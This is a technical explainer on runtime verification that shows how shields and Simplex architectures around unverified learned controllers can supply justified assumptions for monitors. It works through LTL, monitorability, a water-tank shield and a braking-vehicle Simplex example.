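# Shields, Simplex architectures and edit automata as sources of assumptions for runtime monitors

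## What is a runtime monitor, and why does it need assumptions?

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another system while it runs and reports whether the run satisfies or violates a required property. Runtime verification, the field that studies monitors, is related to two older techniques, model checking and testing. Model checking examines every possible execution of a system before it is deployed, which requires a precise model of the system. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A monitor checks a single execution, usually the one in progress. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) points out that monitoring therefore works on black boxes, systems for which no model is available.

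Runtime monitoring suits systems with a learned controller, such as a robot controlled by a neural network, because nobody has to understand the network to check what the robot does. But a monitor with no information about the robot has to allow for everything the robot might do next, so it reaches verdicts late for some properties and never for others. An assumption about the robot's behaviour can make an earlier verdict possible, provided there are grounds for the assumption.

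### Traces and properties

A *trace* is the sequence of states or events that a system produces during an execution. For a warehouse robot, each state might record whether the robot is on the pedestrian walkway, whether it is at its charging dock and whether its arm is locked. At any moment, a monitor has read only a finite trace. The theory nevertheless treats complete executions as infinite and defines a property as the set of infinite traces that count as good. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, defend this choice by arguing that the system's behaviour doesn't end when the observation ends.

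Much of the literature writes properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- *Always* (G or □) means that a condition holds at every step: the robot is never on the walkway.
- *Eventually* (F or ◇) means that it holds now or at some later step: the robot reaches its dock.
- *Next* (X or ○) means that it holds one step later: at the next step the robot stands still.
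- *Until* (U) means that one condition holds at every step before another one comes true: the arm stays locked until the operator gives the release signal. The second condition has to come true at some point, so an operator who never gives the signal makes the formula false.

"Next" and "until" would be enough on their own, because "eventually *p*" is short for "true until *p*" and "always *p*" is short for "not eventually not *p*". The operators can also be nested, and monitoring starts to become difficult when they are.

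What matters to a monitor is how much a finite beginning of the trace, a *prefix*, can reveal. A *safety property* is one whose every violation shows in some finite prefix. "The robot is never on the walkway" is of this kind, since a violation has a first moment and the trace up to that moment proves it. A *co-safety property* is the mirror image: every satisfaction shows in some finite prefix, as when the robot reaches its dock. A *liveness property* is one that no finite prefix can violate for good, because whatever has happened so far, some continuation still satisfies it. (Liveness and co-safety overlap. "The robot reaches its dock" is both, while "the robot returns to its dock infinitely often" is only a liveness property.)

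Many properties combine safety and liveness. The one about the arm combines a safety property, that the arm stays locked as long as no release signal has come, with a liveness property, that the signal eventually comes. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part, and Amjad and colleagues have since given a computer-checked proof.

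### How a monitor reaches a verdict

Bauer and colleagues define three possible verdicts for a monitor that has seen a finite trace *u*. The verdict is true if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies the property, false if every infinite continuation violates it, and unknown otherwise. Their example comes from C++, where a program can go wrong if it starts parallel threads before it has finished initialising its global objects. The property is "no spawn until init". The verdict is unknown until one of these events occurs. It becomes false if a spawn comes first and true if init comes first, and no later event can change it. A monitor with only two truth values would have to report "nothing wrong yet" as either true or false, and both would be misleading.

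The verdicts true and false are final under this rule, because once a trace settles the property, every continuation settles it the same way. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) makes this finality one of its two postulates for monitors in general. The other is that a verdict must be based on a finite prefix.

For LTL, a monitor can check every infinite continuation of a trace by using finite automata. The construction first translates the property and its negation into two Büchi automata, which are finite machines that accept or reject infinite traces. In each machine, it then marks the states from which the machine can still accept some infinite trace. The monitor feeds the observed trace to both machines and tracks the states each could be in. While both could be in a marked state, the property can still be either satisfied or violated, so the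 verdict is unknown. Once the machine for the negation can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation can violate the property and the verdict is true. Once the same happens to the machine for the property, no continuation can satisfy it and the verdict is false. In the worst case, the size of the finished monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but in practice it is usually much smaller. On a standard collection of specification patterns, Bauer and colleagues found that almost all the monitors had a size below 100, counting states and transitions.

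### A property that no monitor can settle

A natural requirement for a system with two communicating parts is that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement, written □(request → ◇acknowledgement). A monitor can never reach a verdict on this property from the trace alone, because any finite trace can be continued with acknowledgements forever, which satisfies the property, or with only requests forever, which violates it. Even if a request has waited for an hour, the acknowledgement may come in the next second, and a thousand prompt acknowledgements don't guarantee that the next request will get one.

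An engineer's natural response is to add a deadline. "An acknowledgement follows within ten steps" is a safety property, and a monitor can report the violation as soon as the time runs out. But it's a different property: a system that always answers on the twelfth step violates it and satisfies the original. (Deadlines in real time, as opposed to counted steps, need logics of their own. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) dates the first work on what monitors can handle in such logics to 2025.)

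The request property lacks *monitorability*. Under the usual definition, which goes back to Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks in 2006, a property is monitorable after a finite trace if some finite continuation of that trace would lead to a verdict of true or false. To call a property monitorable outright, we must also say after which traces this has to hold, and Aceto and colleagues point out that the definition can be read in two ways. The weaker reading requires only that some finite trace lead to a verdict, while the stronger requires that every finite trace have a continuation that does.

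The difference between the readings matters in practice. Amjad and colleagues separate them with a formula that, for the robot, could read "the second state shows a full battery, or the robot returns to its dock infinitely often". This property passes the weaker test because a full battery in the second state satisfies it. If the battery isn't full at that point, the property holds only if the robot docks infinitely often. No finite trace can determine that, so the monitor is useless from then on. The stronger reading excludes properties that can make a monitor useless in this way. The request property fails both tests.

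Every safety property passes the stronger one. After any prefix, either some continuation violates the property, and the violation shows after finitely many more steps in that continuation, or none does, and the verdict is already true. Co-safety properties pass by the mirror-image argument, and so does anything built from safety and co-safety properties with "and", "or" and "not". However, monitorability only guarantees that a verdict always remains possible. If the robot stays off the walkway for as long as it operates, a monitor for "never on the walkway" will report "unknown" the whole time.

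### Assumptions and the fourth verdict

Nobody had shown that the system could produce either continuation of the request trace, but there was no reason to exclude them. An *assumption* provides such a reason. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) defines an assumption as a set *A* of infinite traces that represents everything the system may do, so a smaller set is a stronger assumption.

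Under an assumption *A*, the verdict depends only on the infinite continuations that stay within *A*. A finite trace settles the property positively if all of these continuations satisfy it, and negatively if all of them violate it. A property is *monitorable under the assumption* if every finite trace that *A* allows has a finite continuation, also allowed by *A*, that settles the property. If *A* contains all traces, this definition reduces to the stronger reading of Pnueli and Zaks.

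Suppose the monitor may assume that a robot at its dock stays there for good, and that the dock is nowhere near the walkway. Then "never on the walkway" becomes true at the moment of docking, if the robot has kept off the walkway until then. Without the assumption that verdict could never come. (Under a suitable assumption even the request property becomes monitorable.)

The system may also do something that the assumption *A* rules out. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) therefore uses four verdicts. Its assumption is a model, a finite transition system whose runs are the admissible traces. The monitor may observe only part of each state, and at some steps it may observe nothing except that time has passed. The verdict at each point depends on which runs of the model are compatible with the observations so far.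 It is true if there is at least one such run and all of them satisfy the property, false if there is at least one and all of them violate it, and unknown if some satisfy it and some violate it. If no run is compatible with the observations, the verdict is *out-of-model*, written ×.

The words "at least one" matter because when no run fits, it is vacuously true both that every fitting run satisfies the property and that every fitting run violates it. Without the fourth verdict, the definition would allow both answers.

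A small example from the same work produces all four verdicts. The property is that an event *p* never occurs, and the assumption is that *p* occurs at most once. The verdict is unknown at first, because *p* might still occur, and becomes false when it does. An operator then repairs the fault and resets the monitor, so that it evaluates the property afresh from the present step but keeps its record of the past. The verdict becomes true, because *p* has already occurred once and, under the assumption, won't occur again. If *p* does occur a second time, the verdict is ×. "True" is therefore less final here than for a monitor without assumptions, since × can still replace it. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends the scheme to events with exact or approximate times, and treats × as a sign that the assumption needs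 revision.

### Where an assumption can come from

The definitions allow an assumption to be any set of traces, but a user needs a reason to believe that the real trace lies in that set. According to Henzinger and Saraç, assumptions can come from knowledge about the system, knowledge about its environment, or another monitor connected to the first. For instance, a monitor for a real-time system can assume that the clock ticks infinitely often, and a secondary monitor can use the result of a primary one. Cimatti and colleagues add that engineers often have models from the system's design, and that its operators also have knowledge about it.

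They also observe that people who think they are monitoring a black box are often already making assumptions. For example, someone might check that an embedded device has started properly by watching for an LED that blinks and then turns steady within a certain time. A boot failure can't be seen directly from outside, so the check assumes that the LED works.

Assumptions are hard to justify for a learned controller that hasn't been verified. An assumption is a claim about every trace the system can produce, including those nobody has seen yet. For a conventional program, the design can support such a claim. A neural network's weights determine what it computes, but they don't come with a description of the traces that will result once it acts in the world. Test runs show some of the traces that can occur, but they can't rule out others. Bauer and colleagues mention techniques for learning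 a model of an unknown system from its behaviour and then verifying the model, but someone would still need evidence that the model covers the next run. If somebody has proved a property of the network itself, that proof can support an assumption like any other proof.

It also does not help to assume that the controller does what its designers trained it to do. If we assume that the robot never enters the walkway, a monitor for that same property reports "true" before the robot has moved, without having checked anything.

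The claim can instead rest on a different component, a *verified wrapper*. This is a smaller program that every action of the controller must pass through and that can block, replace or add actions, together with a proof that its output has some property whatever the controller feeds into it. The wrapper may be a shield, which lets through only actions from which the system can still stay safe; a Simplex architecture, which switches from the unverified controller to a trusted one when necessary; or an edit automaton, which suppresses and inserts actions in the stream. The proof, like the monitor, treats the controller as a black box, so it too requires no understanding of the network. As long as the world responds as the proof assumes, only some traces can still occur, and the set of those traces is a candidate for *A*.

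## What does a shield guarantee about the actions it lets through?

An algorithm computes which actions a shield permits, using a safety specification and an *environment model*, which describes how the world can respond to each action. The algorithm doesn't take the controller as an input, so the same shield can be used with a neural network, a conventional program or a random number generator.

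### From circuits to learning agents

Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them for circuits that are too complex for model checking, or whose supplier doesn't disclose the source code. One example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may use any number of sensors, timers and optimisation algorithms, but only three properties are critical: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both lights are red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other.

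The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of these properties. It must do this within the same step, because it can't halt the lights or insert extra time. Bloem and colleagues added a bug to the controller that occasionally switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield replaced that output with red for both roads and passed the next output through unchanged.

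This shield needs no environment model because its properties concern only the lights, which it sets itself, and the emergency signal. A shield for a robot or a valve has to account for the physical effect of an action, which may come seconds later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore compute the shield from both a specification and a model. They apply it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent will also try dangerous actions, and it receives the penalty for a crash only after crashing.

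### Computing a shield for a water tank

Their running example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and has to learn which filling levels save energy. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and while it is closed, nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In LTL, with one step per second:

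□(level > 0) ∧ □(level < 100)
∧ □((open ∧ ○close) → (○○close ∧ ○○○close))
∧ □((close ∧ ○open) → (○○open ∧ ○○○open))

The construction starts with two finite automata that read the same sequence of observations and actions. The specification automaton enters an error state as soon as the sequence violates the specification. The model automaton enters its own error state when the tank does something that the model rules out, such as gaining 5 litres in a second. The model may allow behaviour that the real tank never shows, as long as it doesn't exclude anything the tank can do. It can also leave out whatever has no bearing on safety, which may make it much smaller. For an instance of the arcade game Pac-Man, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, put the safety-relevant model at roughly 10¹² states and the full one at 10⁵⁰.

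The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game. One player, the system, picks the actions, and the other, the environment, picks what happens in response. A state of the game is a pair with one state from each automaton, and the system wins if the play never leaves the set

F_game = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

Here Q and Q_M are the sets of all states of the specification automaton and the model automaton, and F and F_M are their subsets of non-error states. A game state is therefore good if the specification hasn't been violated or the environment has departed from the model. For the tank, the game has 602 states once we merge all specification violations into one state and all departures from the model into another.

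The next step is to compute the *winning region* W, the set of states from which the system can stay in safe states forever, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which searches backwards from the unsafe states. The search marks the unsafe states as dangerous, then adds every state where, for each available action, the environment has a response that leads to a dangerous state. It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to add. The remaining states form W, and the computation takes time linear in the size of the game. The shield permits an action if it leads to a state in W however the environment responds.

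Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve opened two seconds ago, so it must stay open for one more. This state is dangerous because closing the valve would break the three-second rule, and keeping it open could bring the level to 100. A level of 96 litres with two seconds to go is also dangerous, because a second later the level could be 98 with one second to go. If the level is 94 litres and the valve is closed and free to move, the shield forbids opening it, because that could lead to 96 litres with two seconds to go. The state itself is still in W, since the valve can stay closed. At 93 litres, opening is safe because the level can reach at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 before the valve is free to close again, and the specification automaton treats only levels above 99 as too high. The shield therefore forbids opening above 93 litres, even though the tank still has room for several more.

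The lower limit follows from the same reasoning. Once closed, the valve stays closed for three seconds, and the level can fall by 3 litres in that time. Closing at 4 litres leaves at least 1, and if the valve then opens, an inflow of at least 1 litre per second makes up for an outflow of at most 1. Closing at 3 litres could leave the tank dry. The shield therefore opens the valve when the water runs low and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

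### Offering a list or replacing an action

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. Alshiekh and colleagues call these arrangements *preemptive* and *post-posed*. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it with a permitted one if it is forbidden. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked permitted one. If none of the ranked actions is permitted, the shield can use any permitted action, so it doesn't need the separate trusted controller that a Simplex architecture has.

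With either a preemptive or a post-posed shield, the environment receives only permitted actions, so a downstream monitor can rely on the same guarantee. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, which works only if something forces the agent to choose from it. Könighofer and colleagues mention that several popular learning algorithms have variants that accept a mask of forbidden actions, and the code that applies this mask becomes part of the wrapper. A post-posed shield doesn't depend on the agent in this way, and works even with an agent that has already finished training and has no information about the shield. It must stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

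### What the proof establishes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two things about any trace that the environment, the agent and the shield can produce together. First, the shield always has at least one action to permit. Second, the specification automaton can reach its error state only if the model automaton has reached its own, which means the specification can be violated only once the environment has departed from its model.

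"Once" allows the violation and the departure from the model to happen in the same step, as when a burst pipe pushes 20 litres into a nearly full tank. The shield is proved to prevent any violation before the environment first departs from the model. This guarantee is stronger than the conditional statement "if the environment always follows the model, the specification always holds", which would still be true if the shield let the tank overflow today and the environment departed from the model tomorrow.

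The condition about the model enters the construction through the second part of F_game, which counts every departure from the model as a win for the system. If departures counted as losses, the environment could win from any state by departing at once, and the winning region would be empty. If we left the model out of the game, the level could jump from 50 litres to 100 in a second, and again no action would be safe.

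The same rule removes all protection after a departure. Alshiekh and colleagues call the merged state for departures the *paradise state* because the system has won there no matter what follows, so the shield permits every action in it. If the level rises while the valve is closed, which the model rules out, the agent could from then on open the valve and overflow the tank without the shield intervening. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to add a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking a vehicle or landing a drone, but the proof doesn't cover what happens in those states.

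The proof also covers only the observations that the shield receives, so a failure may occur without any visible departure from the model. If the level sensor is stuck at 50 litres, the recorded trace can satisfy the specification while the tank overflows. Könighofer and colleagues give a similar example from robotics, where a shield can keep the system out of states marked as collisions but can't ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

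In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents never violated the specification in two grid worlds, a driving simulation or the Atari game *Seaquest*, whereas an unshielded driving agent was still crashing at the end of its run. These results show that the software works and that a shielded agent can still learn, often faster than an unshielded one. They provide little evidence about whether the model a shield relies on would be accurate in practice, because all the environments were simulated and the model was exact in the grid worlds.

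### Minimal interference

At the farm-road crossing, a circuit that permanently shows red to both roads satisfies all three critical properties, but nobody can get through. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require *minimal interference*, which means the shield may change the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Their shields start to deviate only when the controller has made a violation unavoidable for some future inputs, and then for at most *k* consecutive steps. If the controller makes a second mistake during that recovery period, the shield enters a mode in which it still enforces the properties but no longer limits the size of its changes.

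For learning agents, minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if the environment could afterwards force a violation without departing from the model. The proof uses a second environment that matches everything observed so far and gives every finite sequence of responses allowed by the model a positive probability. If the shield allowed a blocked action there, a violation would have a positive probability whatever the agent did later. The observations so far fit both environments, so the shield has to block the action in both.

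How much a shield interferes therefore depends on how precise the model is. Opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless if the inflow were 1 litre per second and someone was running a bath. But the model doesn't exclude the worse case, so the shield blocks the action. A tighter bound on the inflow would let the shield permit more actions.

Because the shield interferes minimally, any trace that stays within the winning region remains possible. Among wrappers that guarantee the specification under this model, the shield therefore gives a monitor the weakest assumption. That assumption is still slightly stronger than the specification. A trace in which the valve opens at 95 litres and the tank happens not to overflow satisfies all four parts of the LTL formula, but a shielded tank can't produce it while the model holds.

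### Why the guarantee is a safety property

A trace can break the shield's guarantee only by leaving the winning region while the environment still conforms to the model. This happens at a particular step, and the trace up to that step proves it, so the guarantee is a safety property. It doesn't ensure that anything useful ever happens. For example, a shielded warehouse robot could stand still beside the walkway forever and never reach its dock, and the shield would have nothing to block.

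Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can support a liveness property under a further assumption about the agent. For example, the shield keeps a drone from draining its battery before it arrives, and the agent explores at random often enough to eventually find the destination. However, the shield doesn't guarantee this exploration, and assuming it of an unverified controller is the kind of claim we were trying to avoid.

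The other option is to replace the liveness property with a deadline, which a shield can enforce. Bloem and colleagues did this with several standard LTL patterns. For "*p* happens within 256 steps", the computation took 33 seconds and produced a circuit of 134 logic gates. For a more intricate pattern, it took 377 seconds and produced 13,140 gates, even with a deadline of only 16 steps.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

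Sometimes no action is absolutely safe. If a gust of wind can push a drone into a building from anywhere in a street, an absolute shield would have to keep the drone out of the street. A *probabilistic shield* allows actions that carry a small risk. Its environment model is a Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each possible result of an action.

Könighofer and colleagues define such a shield with a risk limit ε and a horizon of *h* steps. An action counts as safe if, after it, the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps is at most ε. The horizon is necessary because an event with a small probability at every step will almost certainly happen given enough steps. "Minimal" means that the calculation assumes the safest possible choices from then on, so the actual probability can exceed ε if later choices are less safe.

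Their example has four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next step. The specification limits the probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps to 0.1, so an agent may take B at most once. At the first step the shield permits B, because the total risk is exactly 0.1 if only A follows. If the agent survives, the shield permits B again at each later step by the same calculation. An agent that takes B every time avoids the bad state with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so its risk over the whole trace is about 0.34, more than three times the limit, although the shield worked as defined at every step.

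The article acknowledges the problem without calculating the figure, and compares three options. The shield can judge each step as above, permit B only if the agent hasn't taken it before, or forbid B entirely. The article chooses the first option. It objects that the second is hard to compute and blocks actions because of earlier risks, even when those risks caused no harm. The objection about earlier risks is reasonable when deciding what to do now, since a danger the agent has already survived doesn't make the next step more dangerous. But a bound for the whole trace, which a monitor would need, has to include the risks the agent took along the way.

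An earlier design by Jansen and colleagues has the same weakness. Their *δ-shield* permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest available action, so with δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This risk, too, assumes the safest choices later, and they acknowledge that a series of bad choices may violate the specification with high probability. In their Pac-Man experiments, the shield looked ten steps ahead. Against one ghost on a small board, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts on a larger board, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because ten steps were too few to avoid being surrounded. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) computes a similar shield during the run, for the decisions that the agent may face next.

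### Bounding the risk of the whole trace

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, a shield cannot in general both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with agents that already respect it.

The argument uses a coin toss. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot starts in the left or the right aisle, and each aisle offers one harmless action and one that is certain to cause a crash. The probability of a crash may be at most 0.5. A robot that would crash only in the left aisle respects this limit, and so does one that would crash only in the right. A shield that interferes with neither robot has to permit the crash in both aisles, so it also lets through a robot that would crash every time. This happens because the shield observes only the aisle the robot is in, while compliance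 with the limit also depends on what the robot would have done in the other.

If we give up minimal interference, we can bound the risk over the whole trace. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add a risk budget to the state. With each action, the agent declares a budget for every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its minimal risk. An unsafe state has a minimal risk of 1, so it needs a budget of 1. In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B and keeps a budget of *q* if it survives, the rule requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *q* ≤ 0.1, so *q* = 0 and the shield permits only A from then on. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching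 an unsafe state stays within the initial budget.

The proof requires the true probabilities of everything relevant to safety, and these are harder to justify than the bounds in the tank model. An engineer can read the maximum inflow off a data sheet but has to estimate the chance of a gust from measurements. Some newer methods use learned estimates instead. *ProSh* (2025) also uses a risk budget but replaces the known model with a learned estimate of risk, so its guarantee is only as good as that estimate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent explores and computes the shield from them.

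Even if the probabilities are known exactly, the budget makes crashes rare but doesn't rule them out, so a monitor's assumption still has to include traces that end in a crash.

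## What does a Simplex architecture guarantee about the system's state?

A Simplex architecture consists of two controllers and a *decision module* that chooses which of them acts in each control period. The *advanced controller*, which may be a neural network, performs well but is unverified. The *baseline controller* is simpler and more cautious, and has been proven to keep the system safe if it takes over in time. If the decision module and the baseline controller work correctly, the system never leaves a certain set of states, whatever the advanced controller does. The designer of a runtime monitor can therefore assume that the system's state stays in that set.

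### Using a component that nobody can verify

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems and update control software while it ran.

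Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting as an example. Bubble sort is verified but slow, and a faster program is too complicated to verify. We can still use the fast program if a small verified component allows it only to reorder the list, not to change, add or delete items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list. The list always ends up sorted, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, treats Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

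A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha proposes checking the state that the command would lead to. Even a poor command is allowed if the simple controller could still stabilise the system from that state. He cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software was new and complex. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, in service for over 25 years, and the normal controller was supposed to stay within the range of states that the secondary one could handle.

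The unverified controller can also be a pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. "Run time assurance" is the paper's name for the wider family of designs that includes Simplex.

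### Why the module must switch early

The decision module can't wait until the system is about to break a rule. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's article, Foo compares waiting that long to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that currently break no rule from the smaller set of states in which a given controller can keep obeying the rules forever. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the first set but not the second, because no braking system can stop it in time.

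In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) call the smaller set the *recoverable region* of the baseline controller. We call it *R*. *R* contains no unsafe state, and if the baseline controller acts from a state in *R*, the next state is also in *R*.

The safety proof is an induction over control periods. The system starts in *R*, and if it is in *R* at the start of one period, it is also in *R* at the start of the next. This is because the module leaves the advanced controller in charge only if every state the system could reach by the end of the period is in *R*. Otherwise the baseline controller acts, and the system stays in *R* because of how we defined *R*. For a physical system, the proof must also cover the time within each period.

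*R* plays the role of a shield's winning region. The winning region contains every state from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe, while *R* contains only states from which this particular baseline controller keeps it safe. If the baseline controller can only brake, *R* excludes states in which a driver could still steer around an obstacle. A Simplex architecture may therefore intervene earlier than a shield built on the same model, and give a monitor a stronger assumption.

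### A braking example

A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at distance *d* with speed *v* = 10 m/s. The baseline controller brakes at *b* = 5 m/s² until the vehicle stands still, which takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) = 10 m. The recoverable region is therefore

d ≥ v²/(2b).

Braking preserves this condition, because the distance to the obstacle and the remaining braking distance shrink by the same amount. (In the limiting case the vehicle stops right at the obstacle, so a designer would add a margin.)

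The decision module acts every *T* = 0.1 s. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at the maximum of *a* = 2 m/s² for the whole period. The vehicle then travels *vT* + *aT*²/2 = 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.2²/10 ≈ 10.40 m to stop. The advanced controller may therefore keep control only if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≈ 11.41 m.

If the vehicle starts the period 11.42 m from the obstacle, it ends the period 10.41 m away and can just stop in time. If it starts at 11.40 m, it ends at 10.39 m, about a centimetre less than it needs to stop. The vehicle gets closer and faster throughout the period, so if it can stop in time from where it is at the end, it can also do so from any earlier moment in the period.

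If the module can read the proposed command, it doesn't have to assume full acceleration. If the command is to hold the speed at 10 m/s, 11 m is enough. Phan and colleagues list three ways to check the command: shrink *R* by the most the state can change in one period, simulate the command for one period, or compute all the states the system could reach.

The architecture guarantees that *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*), but not that the 11.41 m condition holds. After the baseline controller has taken over, the vehicle can be at 10.5 m with a speed of 10 m/s. This state is in *R*, although the advanced controller is no longer allowed to act there.

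*R* is rarely such a simple formula. Foo describes Sha's method for systems that can be approximated by linear equations. The operating limits, such as a maximum engine speed, enclose a region of the state space, and a numerical solver finds the largest ellipsoid within it that the system never leaves under the baseline controller. The module switches to that controller at the ellipsoid's boundary. For some chemical processes no precise model exists, so engineers may have to determine *R* by experiment, and the guarantee then depends on the quality of the experiments.

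### What the guarantee needs

The first requirement is correct sensing. If the sensor reports 11.42 m when the true distance is 10.42 m, the advanced controller may accelerate for another period, and the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s. If the error had a known bound, the module could prevent this by subtracting the bound from every reading. Obstacles that the sensor doesn't detect are harder to deal with. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical algorithm for laser-scanner data that is proven to detect any obstacle whose height is at least a constant plus a multiple of its distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the vehicle can stop for obstacles of a given height, but the guarantee doesn't cover lower ones.

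Second, the brakes must work as modelled. If a wet road reduces *b* to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. From a distance of 10 m, which satisfies the exported condition, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

The module must also decide in every period. If it approves the advanced controller at 11.42 m and misses the next decision, the vehicle can accelerate for 0.2 s. Full braking after that still ends in a collision at about 3.8 m/s.

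Bansal and colleagues, including Sha, state similar requirements in general terms. The check must never approve an unsafe action. The system must start in a set of states from which the safety layer always has a safe action that leads back into the set. The safety software must also be operating within the conditions for which its designers proved it correct. They prove from these assumptions that every executed action satisfies the safety constraints. However, the assumptions require only the fallback action to lead back into the set. The induction also needs approved actions from the learned component to do so, so the constraints have to include this condition.

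### Returning control to a neural network

In the traditional architecture, the baseline controller keeps control forever once it takes over, so the vehicle in the example would stop in front of the obstacle and stay there. Neural Simplex lets control return to the neural network and retrains the network in the meantime.

The condition for returning control must require more than the absence of immediate danger, or the two controllers could alternate every few periods. Phan and colleagues return control either when a simulation of the neural controller predicts that no switch will be necessary for a certain number of steps, or when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. The system remains safe as long as the network's next command passes the usual check whenever the module returns control. The induction then works as before, and the exported guarantee is still that the state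 stays in *R*.

Retraining the network doesn't affect the proof, which doesn't cover the network's own behaviour. That behaviour can differ greatly from the wrapped system's, as an experiment with an inverted pendulum shows. Researchers trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable action with the baseline controller's action and having the network learn from the replacement. They trained others by penalising the network for its own unrecoverable action. In tests from 1,000 starting states, the networks trained on replacements produced unrecoverable actions in every run, and those trained with penalties produced none. A wrapper could have kept the pendulum safe with either kind of network, so the exported guarantee wouldn't be evidence that the network itself had become safe.

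### Replacing the proof with a check at runtime

A baseline controller can be hard to prove safe in advance, especially if it uses a neural network or solves an optimisation problem at every step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) describes a design that does not require such a proof. The baseline controller proposes a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the advanced controller's next command. The decision module accepts the plan only if it can show that the system would stay safe while carrying it out and then repeating the plan's last command forever.

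For the braking vehicle, a plan could be "accelerate for one period, then brake to a standstill and keep the brakes on". If the module accepts it, the vehicle accelerates for one period and the module stores the rest. If the next plan is unsafe, or the module can't finish checking it in time, the vehicle carries out the stored plan and brakes. A slow check therefore leads to unnecessary braking instead of a collision, provided the module still issues the stored command on time.

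The induction is now about the stored plan. The system begins with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe one, so the next command always comes from a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty. A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about interference. The advanced controller acts at every step if its commands are always recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

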